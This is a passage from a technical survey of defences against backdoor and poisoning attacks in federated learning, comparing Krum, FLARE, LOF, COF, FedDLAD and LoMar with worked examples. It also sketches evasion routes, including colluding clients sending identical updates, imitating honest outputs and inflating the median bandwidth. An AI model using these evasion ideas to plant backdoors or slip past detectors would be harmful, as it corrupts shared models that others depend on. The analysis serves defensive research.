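Attackers can lower their scores by submitting identical updates. Suppose that seven honest updates are all a distance s apart, and that three identical malicious updates are a distance D from each of them, with D greater than s. With n = 10 and f = 3, Krum uses five neighbours. An honest update scores 5s². A malicious update has two neighbours at distance zero and three at distance D, so it scores 3D². Krum therefore picks a malicious update whenever D is less than about 1.29s. Mean distance is more vulnerable, because it gives malicious updates the lower score until D reaches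 about 1.67s. The k-distance still ranks the updates correctly, because it is D for the malicious ones and s for the honest ones, but it would fail too if D were less than s.

*ProDiGy* (2025) addresses collusion by combining a score that rewards an update for being close to others with one that penalises groups of suspiciously similar updates. This makes it harder to benefit from sending copies, although honest clients with nearly identical data could presumably be penalised too.

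### Counting appearances in other updates' neighbour lists

The server can also ignore the size of the distances and count how many other updates have a given update among their k nearest neighbours. An update with a low count is suspicious. *CFOF* (2019) describes this reverse-neighbour count as the basis of an older outlier detector, ODIN.

For the updates 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with k = 3, the counts are 2, 4, 5, 5, 2 and 0. (Updates 0 and 4 are equally far from 2, so either could be its third neighbour. These counts use 0.) The malicious update, 10, has three neighbours like every other update, but it is not among the three nearest neighbours of any other update. Its count would still be zero if its value were 1,000, so the count does not distinguish moderate outliers from extreme ones.

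Counts of how often an update appears in other updates' neighbour lists are more resistant to copying than average distances. In the calculation with three identical malicious updates, as long as D is greater than s, each malicious update appears only in the lists of the other two. The seven honest updates fill the other 44 places, an average of about 6.3 each.

Hubness makes the counts less informative in high dimensions. *CFOF* warns that most points can become antihubs with identical low counts, so the detector would flag nearly everything as an outlier. Even in small federations, ties are common because the counts are small whole numbers.

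FLARE, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, turns these counts into weights. The server runs every client's model on ten clean examples from one class and records the output of the second-to-last layer, giving ten vectors per client. It compares clients using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is small when two sets of vectors appear to come from the same distribution. Each client's neighbour list contains the nearest half of the clients. If client i appears in c_i lists, the weight of its update is

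exp(c_i) / [exp(c_1) + exp(c_2) + … + exp(c_n)].

For the counts in the example, this formula gives the update 10 a weight of 0.27%. The weighted average is 2.28, close to the honest average of 2. FLARE never excludes a client, but the exponential turns small differences in the counts into large differences in weight. The updates 2 and 3 together receive 81% of the weight, while the honest updates 0 and 4 receive about 2% each.

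In Wang and colleagues' tests, FLARE reduced the success rate of the backdoor designed for Krum to zero on all three image collections. Without an attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.0%, a little below that of plain averaging. With 20 clients, the defence worked well when fewer than 30% were malicious, and less well above that. The researchers also tested an attacker who tried to imitate the honest clients' second-to-last-layer outputs. The attacker received at least an average weight in two rounds, but the backdoor did not work in those rounds either.

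These are strong results, but FLARE differs from Krum in both its inputs and its scoring rule, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from counting neighbours and how much from using model outputs.

### One distance scale for every client

A cut-off on the k-distance, the mean distance or the Krum score applies the same standard of closeness to every client. This is reasonable if all honest updates are about equally spread out. When clients' data differ, some honest clients may form a loose group whose members are far from each other and from everyone else. An attacker just outside a tight group can then have a lower score than an honest client in the loose group, so any cut-off that excludes the attacker also excludes the honest client.

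Tijani and colleagues acknowledge that the margin that keeps attackers out disappears as honest clients become as far from each other as from the attackers. Their experiments used only equally distributed data, and they cite work by Karimireddy and colleagues in which attacks that exploit unequal data defeat Krum.

Reverse-neighbour counts do not depend on a fixed distance, but they penalise small groups. If three honest hospitals have similar but unusual patients, each may appear only in the nearest-neighbour lists of the other two, as three colluding attackers would. Wang and colleagues tested FLARE on the clothing images with clients that each held only some of the classes. Two backdoor attacks succeeded 1.6% and 5.0% of the time under FLARE, compared with 75% and 100% under Krum. These figures measure how well FLARE stopped the attacks, and they could be low even if honest clients lost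 most of their influence.

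## Scoring by the local outlier factor and its variants

When some honest updates form a loose group and others a tight one, the server needs a standard of closeness that depends on the local density. The local outlier factor (LOF) provides one by dividing the density around an update's neighbours by the density around the update itself. An honest update in a loose group scores about 1 because the two densities are similar.

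Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues illustrated the need for such a score in *LOF* (2000) with a drawing of 502 points: a loose cluster of 400, a dense cluster of 100, and two outliers, one of them just outside the dense cluster.

### Building the score

The server calculates LOF from the table of distances in four steps:

1. For each update, it finds the k-distance. The update's neighbours are all the others within that distance, so ties can produce more than k of them.
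2. For each update p and each neighbour o, it finds the reachability distance, which is the larger of the distance between them and the k-distance of o: reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}.
3. It averages the reachability distances from p to its neighbours. The inverse of this average is the local reachability density of p, or lrd(p).
4. It calculates lrd(o) / lrd(p) for every neighbour o and averages the results. This average is LOF(p).

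The table shows a worked example of a round with one parameter and k = 2. Four honest clients send 0, 1, 2 and 3, another four send 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a malicious client sends 8.

| Update | Neighbours | k-distance | Mean reachability distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 8 (malicious) | 3, 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.67 |
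| 40 | 50, 60 | 20 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 40, 60 | 10 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 50, 70 | 10 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 60, 50 | 20 | 15 | 1.00 |

The malicious update is 5 away from 3 and 6 away from 2. Both distances exceed those neighbours' k-distances, so they are also the reachability distances, and their mean is 5.5. Each neighbour has a mean reachability distance of 1.5, so the malicious update's LOF is 5.5 / 1.5, or 3.67. The update at 40 has a larger mean reachability distance, 15, but its neighbours have the same mean, so its LOF is 1.

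The k-distance ranks all four loosely spread honest updates above the malicious one, so any cut-off low enough to catch the malicious client would also exclude half of the honest clients. With LOF, any cut-off between 1 and 3.67 separates the malicious client from all the honest ones.

### Why the reachability distance includes smoothing

Step 2 replaces any distance shorter than the neighbour's k-distance with that k-distance. Breunig and colleagues introduced this to reduce random variation, since two updates well inside a neighbourhood may differ slightly in their distance from its centre for no meaningful reason. A larger k strengthens the smoothing.

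In the example, if plain distances replaced reachability distances, the honest updates at the ends of the two groups (0, 3, 40 and 70) would score 1.5, and those in the middle would score 0.83. The malicious update would still stand out at 4.58, but a cut-off just below 1.5 would now exclude four honest clients.

The LOF formula fails when k + 1 clients send the same update, because their reachability distances to each other are all zero and their densities are infinite. Any honest client with one of these copies among its neighbours then has an infinite LOF, so colluding clients could send copies to get honest clients excluded. Breunig and colleagues suggested counting only neighbours at distinct positions. Attackers could evade this fix by adding a little noise to each copy, which would make the densities finite but still very large.

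### LOF when all distances are similar

LOF is a ratio, so multiplying every update by the same number doesn't change the LOF scores. In federated training, updates often shrink as the model improves, and this property means the server doesn't have to rescale its cut-off each time.

However, the LOF ratio changes very little when all the distances are large and nearly equal. If every two honest updates are a distance s apart and a lone malicious update is a larger distance D from each of them, its LOF is D/s. With a million parameters and independent noise of standard deviation 1, honest updates are about 1,414 apart. A malicious shift of length 92 is noticeable in the squared distances but raises LOF only to 1.002. The shift would have to be about 1,580 long to raise LOF to 1.5.

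An honest client with a quarter of the usual data would get a higher LOF than many attackers. Its extra noise puts it √2.5 times as far from typical clients as they are from each other, so its LOF is 1.58. The local comparison doesn't correct for this noise, because the client's nearest neighbours are all typical clients.

These figures assume independent noise in every parameter, which exaggerates the problem for real updates. Breunig and colleagues also ran LOF on 64-dimensional colour histograms of television images and reported reasonable outliers with scores of up to 7. But those images formed clear clusters, such as pictures from one tennis match. The server may first need a representation of model updates in which those from honest clients are close together.

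### Repeated removal

Zhang and colleagues calculate LOF from the distances between clients' dissimilarity matrices, which describe how each model's outputs differ across a set of clean inputs. They set k to half the number of remaining clients, rounded down. The server removes every client with an LOF above 1.5, recalculates the scores for the rest with the new k, and repeats until no score exceeds the cut-off.

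The repetition is meant to deal with malicious clients that hide each other. A malicious update gets a lower score when its neighbours include other malicious updates, because their density is also low. In one example, six honest clients send 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four malicious clients send 9, 11, 13 and 14.5. The scores then change as follows.

| Update | First pass (k = 5) | Second pass (k = 4) | Third pass (k = 3) |
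|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 2.17 |
| 11 | 1.38 | 1.61 | – |
| 13 | 1.46 | 1.75 | – |
| 14.5 | 1.52 | – | – |
| Highest honest score | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

One pass removes one malicious client, while three passes remove all four and keep every honest client. But the later passes help only if the first pass removes a client. If the most distant client had sent 14 instead of 14.5, its score would have been 1.49, and the server would have accepted all four malicious updates.

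Setting k to half the clients also assumes that the honest clients form a single group. In the earlier example with two honest groups, nine clients give k = 4, but each honest update has only three others in its group. The neighbours of each loosely spread update therefore include the malicious update, 8, and the loosely spread updates' scores rise to 2.56. The malicious update scores only 0.95, because its neighbours are now the four tightly packed honest updates, whose own neighbourhoods include it. The first pass removes the four loosely spread honest clients, half of all the honest clients, and the second removes the malicious one.

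### Refining the cut-off

Zhang and colleagues found that 1.5 could be too high when clients' data differ or when many clients are malicious. They therefore added a second version of the procedure:

1. The server makes one pass with the cut-off at 1.5.
2. For each remaining client, it calculates the average distance to the other remaining clients.
3. It treats clients whose average is above the mean as candidates.
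4. If the candidates' average distance exceeds a preset bound, it uses their mean LOF as the new cut-off and resumes the repeated removal.

In the round where the most distant client sends 14, the candidates are the honest client at 0 and the clients at 11, 13 and 14. Their mean LOF is 1.32. With this cut-off, the server removes 11, 13 and 14 on the first pass and 9 on the next. The honest client stays because it scores only 0.98.

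Without the bound in step 4, this version would cause false alarms in clean rounds, because some clients almost always have distances above the mean. Zhang and colleagues set the bound to the largest average distance among honest clients, which they measure in early training rounds or estimate with the server's test data. They argue that attackers gain little from acting early, since later averaging can cancel the backdoor. But if some clients are malicious from the start, they can inflate the bound and prevent the server from ever refining the cut-off.

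### How well LOF detected backdoors

Zhang and colleagues tested their detector with ten clients on five public datasets: handwritten digits, images of clothing, CIFAR-10, news articles, and questions from Yahoo Answers. Zero to four clients were malicious, and the attack came in round 10, 20 or 30. Testing these settings with both equal and unequal client data took 150 runs. The malicious clients added a small square to 20% of their images, or the word "Hoo" to 5% of their texts, and relabelled those examples with the attacker's chosen class.

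The table shows averages over all five datasets. The F1 score combines the share of malicious clients that the detector catches with the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and a perfect score is 1.

| Client data | False positive rate | Share of malicious clients missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.4% | 0% | 0.982 |
| Unequal | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.97 |

The results for individual runs imply that the LOF detector missed one of 300 malicious clients and flagged 15 of 1,200 honest ones. In the 30 runs without an attacker, it flagged one of 300 clients. Spectral, a detector that the server trains beforehand on updates generated from test data, flagged between 30% and 60% of the clients in each of those runs. Spectral's average F1 score was at least 0.35 lower than the LOF detector's for both kinds of client data.

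The researchers also ran the detector during training while four of the ten clients attacked in every round. Under plain averaging, the backdoors worked between 51% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and how the data were divided. With the detector, they worked at most 4.9% of the time.

With the detector, accuracy on clean inputs mostly stayed close to that of plain averaging, and on the text tasks it was much higher because the attack had damaged the averaged model. The largest loss came in a test with clothing images, unequal data and an Apple logo as the trigger, where accuracy fell from 86.7% with plain averaging to 81.7% with the detector. Wrongly excluded honest clients may explain some of this loss. But even a perfect detector might reduce accuracy, because the server also discards what the shared model could have learned from the malicious clients' clean images.

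The detector also caught every client that attacked by relabelling 1s as 7s, with a false positive rate of 2.5% when clients' data differed. It made no errors against backdoors triggered by natural features, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes.

### How far these results extend

Ten clients is a small number for testing a detector. With six honest clients in a run, one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 17%, so the low averages come from combining many runs. The 150 runs are also not independent tests, because they used the same datasets and similar attacks.

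Zhang and colleagues tested with 20 clients only on Yahoo Answers. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 1.8% to 4.2% with their LOF detector and from 2.2% to 7.1% with Spectral. Spectral had the lower rate in four of the eight settings, so the LOF detector's large advantage with ten clients did not hold consistently with 20.

The clients' data also differed only mildly in the unequal split. The researchers divided the data using a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that sum to one. Lower values of its parameter make the shares more uneven. With ten clients and a parameter of 0.9, a client's share of the examples in a class averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, so most clients still have some examples of nearly every class. This is very different from a federation in which some hospitals treat only children, or in which honest clients form separate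 groups as in the example above.

The greatest uncertainty is how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues argue that any backdoor strong enough to matter would change the model's behaviour enough for the detector to flag it. They did not test this argument. The attackers in their experiments who tried to hide only kept their models' parameters close to those of honest models, but the detector compares outputs.

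A better-informed attacker could estimate the honest dissimilarity matrices from its own clean data and train its model to imitate them. The imitation would not need to be exact, because by the calculation above, a lone attacker can be almost 1.5 times as far from the honest clients as they are from each other without exceeding the cut-off. Whether a working backdoor fits within that margin probably depends on the task and the trigger.

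### The connectivity-based outlier factor

LOF works poorly when the honest updates are sparse, because an outlier's neighbourhood may then be no sparser than theirs. *Capabilities of outlier detection schemes in large datasets, framework and methodologies* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2005) describes this as a general weakness of density-based scores. *Enhancing Effectiveness of Outlier Detections for Low Density Patterns* (2002) introduced the connectivity-based outlier factor (COF), which addresses this weakness by measuring how easily an update can be linked to its neighbours.

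To calculate COF for an update, the server builds a chain. It first links the update to its nearest neighbour. It then adds the remaining neighbours one at a time, always choosing the one closest to any update already in the chain. If the links have lengths e_1 to e_k, the average chaining distance is

[2 / (k(k + 1))] · [k·e_1 + (k − 1)·e_2 + … + 1·e_k].

The average chaining distance weights the first link most and the last link least. COF is the update's average chaining distance divided by the mean of its neighbours' average chaining distances. As with LOF, a value near 1 is normal.

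COF has an advantage when honest updates lie along a line, as they might if clients' data varied gradually from one extreme to another. For example, 21 honest updates with two parameters each might lie at (−10, 0), (−9, 0) and so on up to (10, 0), with a malicious update at (0, 3). With k = 8, LOF is 1.03 for the malicious update and 1.25 for the honest ones at the two ends of the line. Any LOF cut-off that catches the attacker would therefore also exclude honest clients.

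Every link between neighbouring honest updates has length 1, but the link from the malicious update to the line has length 3. The malicious update has nine neighbours instead of eight because of a tie. Its average chaining distance is 1.4, and its COF is 1.37. No honest update has a COF above 1, so COF cleanly separates the malicious update from the honest ones, while LOF does not.

COF's disadvantage is that it responds less strongly than LOF to an isolated update in an otherwise even cloud. If honest updates are all a distance s apart and a malicious one is a distance D from each of them, only the first link in the malicious update's chain is unusually long, so the update's COF is 1 + (D/s − 1) · 2/(k + 1). For D = 2s and k = 10, this is 1.18, while LOF is 2. A server that switches from LOF to COF therefore can't keep the same cut-off.

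### FedDLAD

Ding and colleagues use COF as the first stage of FedDLAD. The later stages try to correct the two kinds of error that any detector makes, accepting malicious clients and rejecting honest ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The server calculates COF from the cosine distances between the clients' models and divides the clients into a trusted group and an untrusted group.
2. It checks every coordinate of every update. For each coordinate, it finds the first and third quartiles, Q1 and Q3, across all the clients. If a value is below Q1 − µ(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + µ(Q3 − Q1), the server reverses its sign. A smaller µ makes the check stricter.
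3. It averages the corrected updates from the trusted group to get a reference update. It then readmits up to a fixed number of untrusted clients, choosing those whose corrected updates have the highest cosine similarity to the reference. The similarity must be positive.
4. It combines the reference with a similarity-weighted average of the readmitted updates, weighting the two by the number of clients in each.

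Reversing the sign is an unusual correction because it leaves the value just as extreme. For example, suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one coordinate, and a sixth client sends 6. The average of the honest values is 1.0, and the average of all six is 1.83. With µ = 1.5, the server changes 6 to −6, and the average becomes −0.17. Replacing 6 with the median would have kept the average close to 1.

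Even so, reversal worked much better against backdoors than setting the extreme values to zero or replacing them with the median. With reversal, Ding and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 2.4% across four image datasets. With either alternative, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and even more often on the other three datasets. This may be because some malicious values pass the check and the reversed values help to cancel them.

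The correction may also create a new weakness. An attacker who wants a coordinate to fall sharply could send a large positive value and let the server reverse it. For this to work, the client would still need to be trusted or readmitted. None of the three attacks in the experiments used this method.

### What each stage of FedDLAD contributed

The experiments had 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and half of the clients took part in each round. When data was split unequally among clients, using Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 and 1, FedDLAD kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 4.4% on all four datasets, compared with 81% to 100% under plain averaging. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

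Some of the other defences failed on the harder datasets. With a parameter of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 78.3% of the time under FLAME and 78.6% under MultiMetrics, compared with 2.5% under FedDLAD. Krum held the success rate to 2.1%, but the model's accuracy was only 45.6%, compared with 74.6% under FedDLAD. When clients had equal data, FLAME performed almost as well as FedDLAD overall.

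Ding and colleagues also added the stages one at a time to see what each contributed. With equal data, COF alone was enough to keep the backdoor's success rate at or below 0.5%. The table shows the success rates with unequal data.

| Stages in use | Clothing images | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COF only | 96.3% | 85.6% | 50.0% |
| COF and coordinate check | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
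| COF, coordinate check and readmission | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

COF alone was little or no better than plain averaging on the clothing images and house numbers, where averaging gave success rates of about 95 to 97% and 81 to 84%, respectively, in the main experiments. The coordinate check, which does not use distances between clients, accounts for nearly all of the protection with unequal data. Since the researchers did not test the check without COF, it is unclear whether COF contributed anything in this setting.

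Readmission raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points with unequal data. It slightly increased the backdoor's success on the clothing images but reduced it on the other two datasets. These results suggest that the server recovered useful honest updates, although the test did not measure how many readmitted clients were honest.

With unequal data, Zhang and colleagues got much better results than Ding and colleagues got with COF alone, but the experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. Zhang and colleagues compared model outputs using LOF, and all ten of their clients took part in every round. Ding and colleagues used COF to compare model parameters and sampled 25 of 50 clients per round. Their paper also gives no values for k or the COF cut-off, so poorly chosen settings could have contributed to the failure. Neither group ran the direct test, which would use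 both scores on both kinds of distance with the same clients and attacks.

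## Kernel density scores and the choice of bandwidth

LOF and COF estimate the density around an update by averaging distances. A kernel density estimate instead sums a contribution from each neighbour that shrinks with distance. The results depend heavily on the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the contributions shrink.

### From distances to a relative score

The most common kernel is the Gaussian curve. If an update u has k nearest neighbours at distances x_1 to x_k, and the bandwidth is h, the estimated density at u is

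q(u) = (C/k) · [exp(−x_1²/2h²) + … + exp(−x_k²/2h²)].

The constant C = 1/[(2π)^(d/2) · h^d] makes the volume under each kernel equal to 1. A neighbour at distance h contributes 61% as much as one at distance zero, a neighbour at 2h contributes 14%, and a neighbour at 3h contributes 1%.

The relative score F(u) is the average density of the neighbours v_1 to v_k divided by the density of u itself:

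F(u) = [q(v_1) + … + q(v_k)] / [k · q(u)].

As with LOF, a score of about 1 is normal and a score well above 1 is suspicious. If every update has the same bandwidth, C cancels, so the server doesn't have to calculate h^d for a model with a million parameters.

The table gives the scores for the earlier round in which five honest clients sent 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a malicious client sent 10, with k = 3. (As before, 0 counts as the third neighbour of 2.)

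| Update | F with h = 1 | F with h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.14 |
| 10 (malicious) | 75 million | 11.2 |

Both bandwidths rank the malicious update highest, but no single cut-off would mean the same thing for both.

In *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates* (2014), Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel showed that LOF is close to a kernel estimate. Its kernel is 1/x, where x is the reachability distance, and it uses a harmonic mean instead of an ordinary average. They object that 1/x is not a proper kernel, because the area under it is infinite. A Gaussian density, unlike LOF's, never exceeds C, so colluding clients who send copies can raise an honest neighbour's score only to a finite value, though that value may be very large if the bandwidth is small.

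### Tang and He's relative density score

Tang and He (2016; journal version 2017), in *A Local Density-Based Approach for Local Outlier Detection*, proposed a relative score of this kind for general data. They calculate the density at each point u from its k nearest neighbours, every point that has u among its own k nearest neighbours, and every point that shares at least one of its k nearest neighbours with u.

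In a small federation, this wider neighbourhood can include every client. With ten clients and k = 5, any two clients that are not neighbours must share at least one neighbour, because both lists of five are drawn from the same eight remaining clients. Every client's neighbourhood therefore contains the other nine, and the score is no longer local.

Tang and He also count the point itself when they calculate its density, which limits the score. If the neighbourhood has nine members, the density is an average of ten kernels, including the update's own. Even an infinitely distant update therefore has a density of at least a tenth of the maximum, and its score is at most 10.

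Tang and He tested the score on four public datasets with 16 to 36 features. On three of them, it generally ranked outliers better than LOF did, though the advantage depended on k and sometimes disappeared. On the fourth, a set of satellite measurements, the best method changed with k. They reported results for many values of k but did not compare values of h in the same way, and they describe the choice of kernel width as a drawback of the approach.

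Users of existing software also have to choose a bandwidth. Madsen's *Relative Density-based Outlier Factor (RDOS) algorithm with gaussian kernel* documents an R implementation in which h defaults to 1. That value is arbitrary for model updates. If honest updates are 0.01 apart, a bandwidth of 1 makes almost every score equal to 1.

### How LoMar scores an update

Li and colleagues adapted the relative score to federated learning in LoMar. Bo Tang, one of the researchers behind the original score, was also a co-author. LoMar calculates a separate density for each output label. The server does the following in each round:

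1. It finds the k nearest neighbours of each update, using squared Euclidean distance. The paper limits k to 0.4 times the number of honest clients.
2. It divides every update into blocks of parameters, one for each output label.
3. For each label, it estimates the density of the client's block from the corresponding blocks of the same k neighbours.
4. It divides the neighbours' average density for that label by the client's own.
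5. It multiplies the ratios for all the labels to get the client's score, F.
6. It compares F with a cut-off, which is the smaller of 1 and a value derived from a bound on false alarms, and averages the updates that pass.

Step 2 is simple for logistic regression, which has a single layer. For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, each of the ten labels has 784 weights and one constant, so each block has 785 parameters. In a deeper network, most parameters affect every label. Li and colleagues tested such a network but did not explain how to divide the shared parameters.

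Multiplying the ratios treats the labels as independent, and it can hide the kind of attack the blocks are meant to expose. Suppose an honest client with slightly unusual data has a ratio of 1.2 for each of ten labels. Its score is 1.2^10, or about 6.2. A malicious client with a ratio of 2 for the two labels it attacks and 1 for the other eight scores only 4. Using the largest ratio instead of the product would rank the malicious client higher, at 2 against 1.2, but the score would also be more sensitive to chance variation in a single block.

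### Problems to fix before implementing LoMar

LoMar's published formula and decision rule contradict each other. The formula divides the neighbours' density by the client's own, so isolated updates score high, as in Tang and He's version. But the rule keeps a client if its score F is at or above the cut-off. In the six-client example with h = 3 and a cut-off of 1, the rule keeps 0, 4 and the malicious 10, and discards 1, 2 and 3. The average of the kept updates is 4.67, which is worse than the 3.33 from averaging all six.

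Li and colleagues probably ran their experiments with the ratio inverted. They describe a high F as a sign that an update is near the centre of its neighbourhood. When they raised the cut-off above 1 in a test, the attack had slightly less effect but overall accuracy fell, which they attribute to the loss of clean updates. That result would be expected if typical updates had high scores. In their theorem on false alarms, however, they use the opposite convention, in which a high F is a sign of malice.

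A programmer can either invert the ratio or keep the low scores. In the example, either change keeps 1, 2 and 3, whose average, 2, equals the honest average. Either change also discards the honest clients at 0 and 4, because a cut-off of exactly 1 falls in the middle of the honest scores.

The definition of F also equates two different calculations. The first multiplies each neighbour's densities across the labels and then averages over the neighbours, while the second averages the densities for each label and then multiplies the averages. Suppose there are two labels and two neighbours. One neighbour has densities of 0.9 and 0.1, the other has 0.1 and 0.9, and the client's own densities are both 0.5. The first calculation gives 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and the second gives 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. LoMar's pseudocode multiplies the ratios label by label, so the second is presumably intended.

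Li and colleagues also make a mistake in the kernel, which they call Gaussian but write with the exponent −x/2h instead of −x²/2h². Without the squares, the kernel falls off much more slowly at long distances. A proof in the preprint's appendix squares the distance but not the bandwidth, as Tang and He do. There, h is the square of the usual bandwidth, so Tang and He's setting of 0.01 for one of their artificial datasets is a bandwidth of 0.1. If all the updates grew tenfold, h would have to grow a hundredfold to give the same scores.

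The manuscript by Li and colleagues that a journal accepted in 2021 has the same formulas and rule, so it doesn't settle these questions. Neither version gives the bandwidth h or the number of neighbours k used in the experiments, so anyone trying to reproduce the results has to guess both, as well as the kernel.

### LoMar's test results

Li and colleagues ran their main test on handwritten digits, with 1,000 honest clients and 100 malicious ones training a logistic regression model for 200 rounds. The malicious clients mislabelled one digit as another. The researchers ran similar tests on records of network traffic (KDDCup99), product reviews from Amazon and photographs of faces (VGGFace2). The face test used SqueezeNet, a small deep network, and the others used logistic regression.

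The LoMar paper compared its method with Krum and with FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates point in similar directions. The paper's version of Krum kept most of the updates, so it was closer to Multi-Krum. Each cell in the table gives overall accuracy, then accuracy on the label under attack.

| Dataset | Honest and malicious clients | LoMar | Krum | FoolsGold with Krum | No defence |
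|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,000 and 100 | 91.2%, 97.7% | 88.3%, 5.1% | 81.2%, 99.6% | 88.4%, 7.8% |
| Network traffic | 23 and 3 | 97.1%, 99.1% | 69.2%, 2.2% | 95.7%, 98.5% | 80.0%, 1.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 50 and 5 | 97.0%, 98.8% | 82.3%, 8.4% | 90.1%, 96.0% | 90.0%, 1.5% |
| Faces | 200 and 20 | 89.7%, 83.9% | 86.9%, 78.0% | 88.4%, 83.1% | 87.2%, 78.9% |

On the first three datasets, LoMar almost completely restored accuracy on the attacked label. Overall accuracy was within about two percentage points of its level without an attack. The face results are less informative because the attack barely worked, leaving accuracy on the attacked labels at 78.9% even without a defence.

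In another test on digits, the malicious clients attacked four pairs of labels at once. Overall accuracy was 88.5% with LoMar, 80.2% with FoolsGold, 73.4% with Krum and 70.5% without a defence. It was only 41.5% with FoolsGold and Krum combined, which had been the strongest alternative to LoMar in most of the single-label tests.

Some of the digit-classification results seem inconsistent. Li and colleagues define overall accuracy as the average over all labels. For Krum, they report 81.5% on the eight digits not involved in the attack and 5.1% on the attacked digit. Even if the model classified the remaining digit perfectly, overall accuracy would be only about 76%, but the paper gives 88.3%. The figures without a defence have a smaller discrepancy of the same kind.

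The strength of the attack is also unclear. The paper defines its "malicious ratio" as the share of mislabelled examples in a malicious client's data, but later discusses it as the share of malicious clients. By the first definition, the main setting of 0.1 means that the attackers had about 6,000 false labels in total, while the honest clients had about 60,000 correct labels for the attacked digit. Plain averaging should then have been much more accurate than 7.8%.

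LoMar did less well against attackers who manipulated their updates directly, multiplying them by 10 while training them to stay close to honest ones. At a malicious ratio of 0.4, LoMar's accuracy on digits was 77.2% overall and 63.3% on the attacked digit. It still did better than the alternatives. Under FoolsGold with Krum, accuracy on the attacked digit dropped from 83.5% to 21.4% as the ratio rose.

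Unequal client data reduced accuracy under every defence, which Li and colleagues attribute to false alarms. As they gave each client more examples of a single label, Krum's accuracy on digits fell from 61.2% to 15.5%, while LoMar's fell less. This is encouraging for a local score, but the tests do not separate the benefit of local comparison from that of splitting the updates by label or of the choice of bandwidth, which they held constant.

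### How bandwidth changes the score

Suppose an update is a distance 2r from each of its neighbours, and each of them is a distance r from its own neighbours. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth h, the update's relative score is exp(3r²/2h²). LOF would be 2 whatever the units, but the kernel score can take almost any value above 1, depending on h. The table also shows the effect of counting the update itself (as Tang and He do) with ten neighbours, and of using LoMar's kernel as printed.

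| Bandwidth | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian kernel, counting the update itself | LoMar's printed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3r | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| r | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.65 |
| r/3 | about 730,000 | 1.11 | 4.5 |

According to Madsen's documentation, a small h puts more weight on outlying observations, but this fails when h is too small and each update's density estimate includes its own kernel. At h = r/3, hardly any update receives a noticeable contribution from its neighbours, so each density comes almost entirely from the update's own kernel. The densities are then nearly equal, and the outlier looks normal.

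A constant bandwidth also makes outliers harder to detect if the updates shrink during training. If they shrink tenfold, a bandwidth that began at r has the same effect as 10r did at the original scale, and the score of the same outlier falls from 4.5 to 1.015. LOF avoids this problem because its scores don't change when all distances shrink by the same factor.

Bandwidth affects the ranking of updates as well as the size of their scores. When h is very large, the density depends almost entirely on the average squared distance to the neighbours, which also determines the Krum score. When h is very small, the nearest neighbour supplies nearly all the density. An update with neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 6 is therefore denser than one with neighbours at 3, 3 and 3 if h is below about 4, and less dense above that.

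Relying on the nearest neighbour is dangerous when clients collude. Suppose the earlier example, with seven honest clients a distance s apart, also has three malicious clients that send identical updates at a distance 2s from the honest ones. With k = 5 and h = s, each malicious update scores 1.16, compared with 4.5 for a lone attacker at that distance. With h = s/3, each scores 0.42, lower than the honest score of 1, so the copies make each other look like the most typical updates in the round.

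### Rules for choosing the bandwidth

The standard statistical rules set h from the data, but most of them were designed for a few dimensions. Silverman's rule, named after the author of a well-known textbook on density estimation, gives a good bandwidth when the data are roughly normal:

h = σ · [4 / ((d + 2) · n)]^(1/(d + 4)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single coordinate. As d grows, h approaches σ. But if honest updates differ by independent noise, the distance between them is about σ√(2d), which keeps growing. With 100 updates and d = 201, the bandwidth is 0.96σ and the typical distance is 20σ. A neighbour at that distance contributes about 10^−95 times as much as one at distance zero. With a million parameters, the contribution is smaller than any number that double-precision arithmetic can store, so the server ends up dividing zero by zero.

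Working with logarithms avoids the division but leaves the score sensitive to noise. For d = 201, a chance variation of one standard deviation in a squared distance changes a neighbour's contribution by a factor of about 3 billion. Silverman's rule is designed to choose a bandwidth that estimates the whole density curve accurately, but that bandwidth can be unsuitable for comparing distant points.

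The median distance is an easier choice. The server sets h to the median of the n(n − 1)/2 distances between pairs of updates, so the bandwidth adjusts as the distances grow or as updates shrink during training. This keeps the contributions at a reasonable size.

Attackers can manipulate the median with fewer than half of the clients, because it is taken over pairs of clients. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, only 2,415 of the 4,950 pairs, just under half, contain no malicious client. If every malicious update is the same very large distance from all other updates, that distance becomes the bandwidth. The malicious updates then score at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, however large the distance is, so a server using a cut-off of 2 would accept all of them. The server can reduce the risk by using a lower percentile of the distances or by clipping long updates beforehand.

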